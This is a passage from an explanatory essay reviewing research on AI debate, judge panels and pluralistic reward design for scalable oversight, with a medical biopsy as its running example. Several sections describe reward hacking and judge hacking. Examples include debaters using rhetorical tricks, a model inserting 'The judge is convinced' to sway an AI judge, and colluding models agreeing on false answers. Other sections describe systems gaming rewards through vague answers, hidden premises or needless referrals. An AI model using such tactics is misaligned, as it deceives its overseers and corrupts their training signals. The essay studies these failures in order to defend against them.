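The arrows show accuracy before and after a debate. Debate corrected some of Gemini's assigned errors, but it made the other two models more likely to stick to theirs. Without an assigned belief, the models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, debate could beat consultancy when the debaters quoted from a text that the judge couldn't see, but that the gains were smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding. An assigned belief is also an odd substitute for a real one, because a model that ignores a good argument may be following its instructions.

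The researchers then put the models on panels. In one set, all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the majority held the true belief in exactly half of the panels. The judges read the debate, gave their answers, discussed the case for three rounds and answered again.

In panels of three, judges moved further towards their assigned beliefs during the debate, then back towards each other during the discussion. Judges assigned a true belief went from 91% right to 97% after the debate, then fell to 85% after the discussion. Judges assigned a false belief went from 11% right to 4%, then rose to 15%. The shift during the discussion looks like conformity, since judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

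Conforming to the majority helps a judge only when the majority is right. The majority was right in half the panels, but conformity still hurt slightly more than it helped, because lone judges with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. The judges who were right had reported more confidence, so low confidence doesn't explain why they gave in more often.

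Requiring the panel to agree made this worse. Minority judges then changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' overall accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The drop was mostly in panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. So even two judges who were right could join one who was wrong. The experts who set reference diagnoses in the breast biopsy study also had to agree, though three experienced pathologists have more independent knowledge than three copies of one model.

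Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, with a different personal background for each judge. Their accuracy rose from 58% after the debate to 64% after the discussion, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 51% to 48%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up a wrong answer 28% of the time and a right one 11% of the time. A judge built on a different model may contribute a fact or an argument that the others lack, while copies of one model mostly repeat information the others already have.

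The benefit was modest, however. The mixed panels of seven were already right 61% of the time before they read anything, so the debate and discussion together added about three points. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personal backgrounds at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels, which might have worked as well as discussion. Moving from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any method.

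### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The false beliefs in that study were mostly weak, since few people have strong feelings about supersonic aircraft. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a more divisive subject, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics. With help from GPT-4o, these judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They could question the debaters or the single consultant.

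| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate had a larger advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and slightly raised sceptics'. When a consultant argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one, 61% of sceptics kept the right answer, compared with 40% of mainstream judges. Sceptics may be less inclined to trust a lone AI adviser.

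The two groups were also less divided on the specific claims than their general views suggest. Their accuracy before the debates differed by only two points, a much smaller gap than the one between people with true and false beliefs in the study by Carro and colleagues, although the two groups may have been wrong about different claims. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they amount to fewer than 896 independent tests.

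The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Together with the results on science and technology, this is fairly good evidence that debate helps ordinary people recognise a false factual claim, even one that fits what they already think.

### Rhetoric, judge hacking and the case for juries

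In both of these studies, the debaters had no special knowledge of the judges' weaknesses. A system trained to win might learn to exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an early sign of this problem. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such tactics in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about four detective stories, with one AI model accusing the culprit and another accusing an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy, or a claim placed early to anchor the judge's thinking. The evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a suspect.

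The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to work about equally well, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any one of them. The 30% of judges who correctly noticed which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

This probably overstates how well a randomly chosen trick works, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But a trained debater would also keep the tricks that work. A bigger uncertainty is that only one side used the tricks, and the effects might partly cancel if both debaters learned them.

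Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the gap could be because the two stories in which it spoke first had easier mysteries.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, but there is some evidence that such tactics emerge in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from the verdicts of an AI judge. When the judge heard from only one model, that model learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Letting an opponent reply and then the first model answer helped most when the judge was weak. With this extra turn, a weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as a standard judge without it.

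Another possible defence is to use more judges. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's team also warns that a majority vote will preserve any error most jurors share, however large the jury is.

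This argument depends on the judges being diverse. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. A trick that lowers every judge's accuracy by 8.6 points lowers the majority's by about 13 points, to 52%, so the jury loses more accuracy than a single judge would. If the trick works on only one of the three, the majority's accuracy falls by only about 4 points, to 61%. A debater could still try a different trick on each judge, but it would have to fit all three into one argument, and a judge who sees through one may distrust the rest.

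The results for AI panels support part of this case, since discussion helped only when the models differed. But the results don't show that juries can resist a debater trying to exploit them. The debaters in those experiments argued for fixed answers and had no chance to learn what works on a particular jury, whereas Voudouris and colleagues emphasize the worst case.

*RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty AI judge can distort a jury's plain average score without limit, and proposes a more robust average that tolerates faults in up to half of the jury. This is sensible protection against a judge that is broken or compromised by an attacker, but it would also limit the influence of a minority school of experts.

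### Looking for the crux

All of these debates assign each AI model a side and reward it for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would help the judge more if they tried to settle the question together. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific, on which one of two AI models had been right and the other wrong. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model read the exchange and gave the verdict.

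| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Looking for the crux beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. But debate was a weak baseline, with accuracy close to the 50% expected from picking one of the two models' answers at random. Always accepting the better model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the new method, though a judge might not know which model was better. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge also did better when it read separate arguments from the two models, without any interaction between them.

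The method depended very little on the judge. In each pair, the models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from cases where the model with the right answer gave it up, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The judge had almost no protection against these traps, because it saw two stronger models that agreed.

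This also explains why stronger judges did worse with the new method. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with the new method than with debate, but the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. A capable judge can learn something from two models that keep attacking each other's arguments, and it loses that chance when one of them concedes.

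Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, but debate is partly meant for models that don't. A dishonest model could refuse to concede, or two models with the same hidden aim could agree on a false answer, which the judge would then accept. The method may still be useful for finding out what two honest experts disagree about, but in these experiments the judge almost never received an unresolved crux to decide.

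### When there is no answer key

Each of these studies measures success by how often the judge picks the answer the researchers already know is true. This is the right test of whether debate corrects mistakes, but it can't show what debate does to principled disagreement. Without known answers, the main result of Carro and colleagues would be that 23 of 92 people changed their minds, and nobody could tell whether the debates had improved their judgment.

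Carro and colleagues say they avoided subjective questions for this reason. A debate might shift people's views on such a question without improving them, so a developer couldn't use the shift to judge whether the verdicts are a good training signal. They plan to study these questions separately with other measures, such as fairness.

People can disagree about criteria even when a question has an official answer. Carro and colleagues, for example, count as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. No specialists checked the statements, and a specialist might reasonably object to this one, since the answer depends on how much printed tissue must do before it counts as an organ. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reviews 12 debates on general-knowledge questions that an AI judge got wrong. In six of them, the question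 was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. The study counts these as judge errors, but two careful judges could also disagree about what such a question means.

When a debate has no official answer, researchers may treat disagreement between judges as a fault in the judging. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of AI models to judge 60 debates, and the jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers considered this poor reliability and based their main conclusions on other evidence. But the debaters were told to argue from philosophical principles as well as practical consequences, and judges who weigh those differently would disagree even if each were perfectly consistent.

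One could instead measure neutrality by giving language models questions that divide people, such as ethical ones, and checking whether a debate makes them take sides. This is a good test for a chatbot that talks to people with many different views. It is less useful for oversight, because the judge of a borderline biopsy has to reward one recommendation or the other. A model could also stay neutral when one side has simply made a mistake, in which case a good debate should make it take a side.

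### An experiment with specialists

The judges in the debates about science, COVID-19 and detective stories were all members of the public. The medical studies used specialists, but they voted or talked among themselves without AI debaters to help them. An experiment that combined specialist judges with AI debaters could show which disagreements a debate resolves.

An experiment could start by having pathologists read a set of biopsy slides twice, several months apart, with all the stains and genetic results. For each slide, they would state the probability of cancer and whether they would operate. The researchers would keep the slides on which pathologists gave opposite answers and stuck to them the second time, since passing doubts are unlikely to explain those disagreements. They would add some slides that some of the pathologists had misjudged but whose diagnosis a later test had settled.

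The pathologists would then reread the slides in three groups. One would work alone, for comparison, another would hear from a single AI consultant, and the third would read a debate. Each slide would need two debates, each read by different pathologists. The more persuasive AI model would argue for cancer in one and against it in the other. Several months later, all the pathologists would judge the slides again, to show whether any changes in their answers had lasted.

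| Result on the contested slides | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most pathologists move to the same answer, whichever side has the better debater | They had overlooked something, so the disagreement was resolvable |
| Pathologists follow the better debater | The debate persuaded them without settling the question |
| They agree on the risk but still differ about operating | They weigh the harms differently |
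| They stay divided about the diagnosis, but debate corrects errors on the settled slides | They use different criteria or start from different priors |
| They stay divided, and debate doesn't correct errors on the settled slides either | The debates were poor, or the pathologists ignored them |

The first row of the table needs some caution. If both AI models had learned from textbooks by one school of pathologists, the debater opposing that school might argue badly, and the debates would favour that school every time.

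The two doctors who agree on a 20% risk but disagree about operating would be a useful check on the procedure. A debate about the slide should leave their decisions unchanged. If they came to the same decision without changing their estimate of the risk, the debate would have changed how at least one of them weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation, and scoring the debate by agreement would count that as a success.

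The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose two pathologists disagree on 50% of the contested slides after rereading them alone, and on 35% after a debate. Researchers would need about 170 independent pairs of verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because verdicts from the same pathologist or on the same slide are not independent. Still, the skin biopsy study shows that researchers can recruit well over a hundred pathologists and get them to read slides twice.

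## Designs that keep disagreement visible

If pathologists still disagree after a second reading, a debate and every test, a developer has to decide what an AI system should learn from their verdicts. Pooling the verdicts teaches the system the larger group's answer and hides the smaller group's. Researchers have proposed designs that avoid this by recording who disagreed or what they disagreed about. They have tested most of these designs only on online comments and chatbot answers, so it is still uncertain how well they would work for specialist judgments.

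### Predicting each judge separately

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new item. The user then describes a jury, such as six women and six men, or names its members. The software draws raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries, takes the median jury's rating as the verdict, and reports how often the juries reached different verdicts.

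The model works much like a film recommender. It combines an item's content with what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups, so it can make reasonable predictions of how someone will rate an item even if they have rated only 20 others.

The data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that does not account for who is rating. A version given only the raters' groups, such as race and political affiliation, was off by 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This is encouraging for medicine, where a developer may not know in advance which school a pathologist belongs to.

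Sixteen content moderators then designed their own juries, which changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes were mostly on divisive comments, where 46.4% of pairs of raters disagreed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. But the study can't show that the new decisions were better, because people's opinions are the only reference standard for toxicity.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use a jury that reflects a patient's preferences about quality of life. For the borderline biopsy, a patient who especially fears a missed cancer could choose doctors who share that fear. Each pathologist in the skin biopsy study read 48 slides, which might be enough to learn something about each of them. But the study collected only 8,976 readings, compared with about 538,000 ratings of comments. The pathologists also changed their answers on a third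 of the slides, which limits how well any model could predict a single reading.

A dishonest user could stack the jury. The software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which helps explain a decision but also shows such a user which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries. An AI system trained to win the predicted jurors' approval could also search for answers that the model wrongly predicts the real jurors would like. Taking the median of many juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them. The developer would have to keep comparing the predictions with the real people's verdicts.

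Later work has reduced the training time or data that the approach needs. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that is at least as accurate as jury learning and trains about twice as fast. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each potential juror a reward model, built by mixing a small set of shared reward models in different proportions. Adding a new pathologist would then require only enough of their readings to estimate a few weights.

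*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses juries of AI models and chooses the members for each text by predicting which will be reliable. That makes sense when the judges differ in skill. If they belong to different schools of thought, the result depends on whose verdicts the developer used to define "reliable".

### Learning a range of scores

A developer who doesn't know who gave each rating can still estimate how much the raters differ. In the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. The simpler version uses a normal curve with mean μ and spread σ, and assumes that

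P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The spread represents differences between raters, or between the standards they used, so it doesn't disappear when the developer collects more data.

The researchers tested this on the chatbot ratings, in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. This was 89% for helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% for the two combined. A developer could therefore treat a low figure as a sign that the ratings mix different standards. But no single cut-off would always work, because a second version of the method gave 53% for the harmlessness ratings alone.

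The developer can also use the range to train more cautiously, by rewarding each answer for its 1% quantile, the score that 99% of its range exceeds. For a normal curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 then scores 0.34, while one with a mean of 4 and a spread of 0.5 scores 2.84, so the less divisive answer gets the higher reward.

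| Reward model trained on both kinds of rating | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Second version, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Second version, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model until the researchers switched to the low quantile. The figures measure the reward models' preferences, not the behavior of a chatbot trained with those models.

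A system could exploit this caution by giving vague answers. "Discuss the options with your doctor" has a small spread because hardly anyone objects to it, yet it tells the patient almost nothing. The system could also find unusual answers for which the reward model underestimates the disagreement.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A related approach sorts the raters into groups and protects whichever group is doing worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with one reward model for each group. Their software assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats this until the groups settle. The AI system then learns to maximise

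(the average reward of the group with the lowest average) − β × (the KL penalty)

At each step, the training finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the system in its favour.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model trained on both groups' pooled preferences predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted its choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

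They then compared the trained systems' answers with the original model's. The MaxMin system's answers won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A system with a single reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times as large as the second, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, on only 50 prompts. The software also sorted every simulated rater into the correct group, but it had been given the number of groups. Real pathologists may differ more gradually, and nobody can specify in advance how many schools there are.

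The borderline biopsy shows how strange the results can be. The first of the two doctors assigns operating an expected cost of 0.8 and waiting 1.8. For the second doctor the costs are 2.4 and 1.4. If the system operates on a share q of such patients, the expected costs are

first doctor: 1.8 − q
second doctor: 1.4 + q

The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at q = 0.2. If we ignore the KL penalty, the system should therefore operate on a random 20% of identical patients, regardless of how many doctors belong to each school.

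That figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Each doctor's weights add up to 10, but doubling the first doctor's weights would raise q to 73% without changing any of that doctor's decisions. If we kept the original units but counted only how much worse each doctor does than under their preferred action, q would be 50%. A group could exploit this by exaggerating how bad the other side's answer is.

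The method also works less well for small groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a minority needed to make up about 20% of the raters before MaxMin training brought it close to parity with the majority. Each reward model learns only from its own group, so the smallest group gets the least accurate model. If that group also has the lowest reward, MaxMin trains the AI system to score well on that inaccurate model. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns a common set of features from all the raters and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin.

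*MPO* (2025) points out that MaxMin needs several reward models and compute-intensive training that can become unstable. It proposes a way to combine preferences afterwards that takes less compute. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) finds that a popular training method, which scores each answer relative to a group of others, can treat raters unequally when their rewards follow different distributions. It proposes a modified version of the method.

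### Accepting more than one rating

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and check the grader by how often it matches the majority of human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this check fails when more than one rating is reasonable. It proposes asking raters for every rating they would accept, called a response set.

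Suppose 60 of 100 doctors choose "operate" and 40 choose "wait". All 100 might think either choice is reasonable and have picked one because they had to. Or 60 might accept only the operation and 40 only waiting. The forced choices are the same in both cases. Response sets, which record every option a doctor accepts, would show that 100% of doctors accept each option in the first case, while 60% accept operating and 40% accept waiting in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced choices alone can always recover the response sets.

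Knowing which other ratings people would have accepted can change which grader looks best. When people and an AI model both think two ratings are reasonable, the people may tend to choose one and the model the other, which counts as disagreement even though they share the same view. Researchers tested five AI graders on judging whether comments were toxic, and varied the share of raters choosing "not toxic" or "hard to say" who were assumed to accept "toxic" as well. If none would have accepted it, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, matching people's decisions on 61% of comments. If 30% would have, Claude matched only 55%, while Mistral Small matched 84%. Choosing the grader that agreed most with the majority rating led to Claude in both cases.

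The published version of the study covers nine AI models and 11 rating tasks. The usual method could select a grader up to 31% worse than the one response sets would select.

Response sets, which let people mark more than one rating as reasonable, take more of the raters' time but can save money. In simulations, one response set per item was about as useful as three forced choices. If the developer counted every acceptable rating as correct, a grader could exploit the method by always giving the rating that the most people accept. Comparing the grader's estimates with the share of people who accept each rating makes this harder. A weakness remains for medical judges, because a pathologist who has never considered another school's standard will mark only one rating.

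### "Experts are split" as a verdict

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater wins the argument that ignorance is justified. This would give debaters a reason to report that a question can't be settled. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

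They also give an example from board games. Alice claims that a game will last too long for a 100-move debate to show who would win. Bob tries to win within 100 moves, and Alice tries to hold out. If she survives, she has justified her claim.

Without this requirement, either debater could turn any debate into a draw, worth half a win, just by saying that experts disagree. At least one debater always has a 50% or lower chance of winning, so that debater would lose nothing by asking for a draw. Debate would then be useless, because every debate could end in a draw, including those about slides that any pathologist would call cancer.

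A debater who is sure to lose on the facts risks nothing by falsely claiming that experts disagree, even if the claim requires an argument. The judge therefore needs a way to reject false claims. One option is to require Alice to state how experts divide, which premise they divide over, and why no available test would settle it. The developer could check the claimed division by polling 20 experts and requiring at least six to dissent from the majority's answer. This check would accept about 87% of claims when experts truly divide 60/40, but only about 3 in 10,000 when they divide 95/5.

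Bob could attack the rest of the claim with one counterexample, such as a stain that would lead both sides to agree. He could also show that the disagreement doesn't matter. For instance, pathologists disagree about the definition of atypia, but this is irrelevant if the same slide shows invasive cancer. Polls take expert time, though the developer could run them on a random sample of claims and penalize false claims heavily.

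Irving and colleagues did not test this rule. In their experiment, two AI debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak judge, and every image had a right answer. They also warn that a developer could measure only some failures. It would be obvious if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but the developer might not notice that a debater should have admitted ignorance on a particular question if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

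### Naming the contested premise

A verdict can be more useful if it also states what the experts disagree about. The two doctors accept the same 20% risk and differ only in their weights. By the threshold formula, operating is the better choice at that risk if a missed cancer is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The first doctor considers it nine times as bad, and the second about 2.3 times. The AI system could therefore answer:

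The risk of cancer is 20%. Operating is the better choice if missing a cancer would be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Otherwise, it is better to wait.

Both doctors can reward this answer, although they would act on it differently. The judges have to determine the risk only roughly, because at any risk between 10% and 30%, the first doctor would operate and the second would wait.

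Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Alice would lose if she gave a patient a 20% chance of being ill and Bob showed that the evidence supports 5%, but not merely because the patient might be healthy. Irving and colleagues caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

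Doctors who start from different priors can't agree on the risk itself, but they may be able to agree on how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example of a scan and a blood test, a conditional verdict would be that the two results together double the odds of cancer, which makes the risk 33% under one prior and 67% under the other. If pathologists define atypia differently, they could give the diagnosis under each definition, though the patient would still need to know what follows from each diagnosis.

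The number of conditions can grow quickly. Five contested premises have 32 combinations, and a verdict that listed them all would be hard to use. Many combinations may lead to the same treatment, so the system could merge them, but the judges would then have to check that it merged them correctly.

A system could exploit conditional verdicts by hiding a contested choice in the part that looks settled. For instance, it might arrive at a 20% risk by leaving out slow-growing tumours that some doctors would count, without saying so. It could also give a verdict that is true of any operation, such as "operate if the benefits outweigh the harms". Judges should reward a condition only if a doctor or patient could check it or make the choice it describes.

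### Escalation and common ground

Some disputes deserve more attention before anyone acts, so breast screening programmes send them to a third reader or a meeting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a similar approach to reasoning problems, where three or four AI models from different families answer each question and the majority answer is used. The share of models that agree indicates when to abstain, and a split triggers more computation. The method needs no reward model or labelled data. But if the models share a misconception, they will agree on a wrong answer and nothing will trigger a review.

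Escalating cases before anyone has disagreed about them is harder. The best simple model that Borgohain and Mariathas built to predict disagreement among physicians reached an area under the curve of 0.58. If its scores followed normal distributions, reviewing the 10% of cases it rated most likely to cause disagreement would catch only about 14% of the disagreements.

Collecting several independent verdicts works better but costs more. If experts split 60/40 on a question, at least one member will disagree with the others in 48% of panels of two, 72% of panels of three, and 91% of panels of five. A dissent might be only a slip, so the reviewers should first check whether the dissenter stands by it.

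Escalation helps most when it brings new information. Suppose a further test would show for certain whether the patient has cancer. The first doctor would prefer the test to immediate surgery if it did less than 80% of the harm of an unnecessary operation. The second would prefer it to waiting if it did less than 47% of that harm. Both would therefore accept a test below the 47% threshold, even though they disagree about whether to operate without it.

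Irving and Askell suggest choosing an action that is reasonable on either view, and such an action may exist even when experts can't agree on the facts. The doctors with different priors both put the risk above 30%, so anyone with a threshold of 30% or lower would operate, whichever prior they accepted. The suggestion works well here, without anyone having to decide whose prior was right.

A system rewarded for finding widely acceptable actions might keep recommending one more test, since each test can look harmless by itself. The developer would have to count the harm and delay of the whole series.

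### One biopsy, four training signals

Suppose 100 doctors judge the borderline biopsy. They all put the risk at 20%, but 60 use the first doctor's weights and 40 use the second's. The developer could turn their verdicts into a training signal in several ways.

| Design | Best-rewarded answer | Signal the system receives | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Operate" | 1 for "operate" and 0 for "wait" | The 40 doctors who would wait, and the 20% risk |
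| Distribution | "60% of doctors would operate" | An average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for saying that all would | Why the doctors disagree |
| Conditional verdict | "The risk is 20%. Operate if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm" | One score for the risk and another for the rule | Which weights to use |
| Escalation | "Refer this case" | 0.7 for referring, compared with an average of 0.6 for "operate" and 0.4 for "wait" | The right treatment, until the reviewers reply |

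In the last row, a randomly chosen doctor grades any answer that recommends a treatment, and the developer has set the reward for a referral at 0.7.

The distribution keeps the minority visible, but the system could earn a perfect record by predicting doctors' opinions without learning anything about cancer.

The conditional verdict lets the developer check the risk estimate against later diagnoses where these exist. If 20% of such patients turn out to have cancer, a forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16, and a forecast of 60% has one of 0.32. The reward for the estimate then depends on what happened to the patients. Where nobody can find out what happened, the developer has to rely on the judges' estimates, which may share the same mistakes.

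Escalation gives the system the least information at first. Reviewers add a fact about the patient if they order a test, but if they only vote, the system just gets the majority's answer through a longer and more expensive process.

### Does training need a single answer?

Training needs a number for each answer as its reward, and all four signals provide one even when the profession is divided. A system can be penalized for saying that the risk is 5%, or that every doctor would operate, without anyone deciding whether the operation is right.

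The objection is stronger for systems that act on their own. An AI agent that controls a treatment can't both operate and wait, so someone has to choose the weights. If a hospital has set a threshold of 15% for all its doctors, the agent should operate when it estimates the risk at 20%. Even then, training the system to estimate the risk separately and applying the threshold afterwards would let the hospital change its policy by changing one number, instead of collecting new verdicts and retraining the system. This works less well when the experts' criteria differ, because a single number can't capture the difference between their standards.

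A developer must also decide which disagreements should stay visible. If the system could justify any answer by finding one expert who supports it, oversight would do little to constrain it. Repeat readings help separate experts' settled views from slips, but they can't rule out a mistake that a group makes consistently.

The other serious objection is that a system that constantly defers to people is useless. The developer can partly control how often the system defers by setting the reward for referring a case. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a referral d, the system does best by referring whenever its chance of being marked correct is below d. With d = 0.7, it would refer the 60/40 biopsy but answer a question that splits experts 90/10. With d = 0.5, it would gain nothing by referring a yes-or-no question, because the majority's answer earns at least 0.5 on average.

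Experts can disagree on nearly half of cases, as in the German melanoma study, so referring every disputed case for review would often be impractical. Reviewers should concentrate on cases where the disagreement affects treatment and a mistake would do serious harm. If two diagnoses lead to the same treatment, a dispute between them may not need review.

A system might still refer easy cases to avoid the risk of a wrong answer. To discourage this, the developer could send a random sample of the referred cases to several judges and withhold the reward whenever they all readily agree. The developer would also have to sample the cases that the system answered confidently, since a system would not refer a dispute it was concealing.
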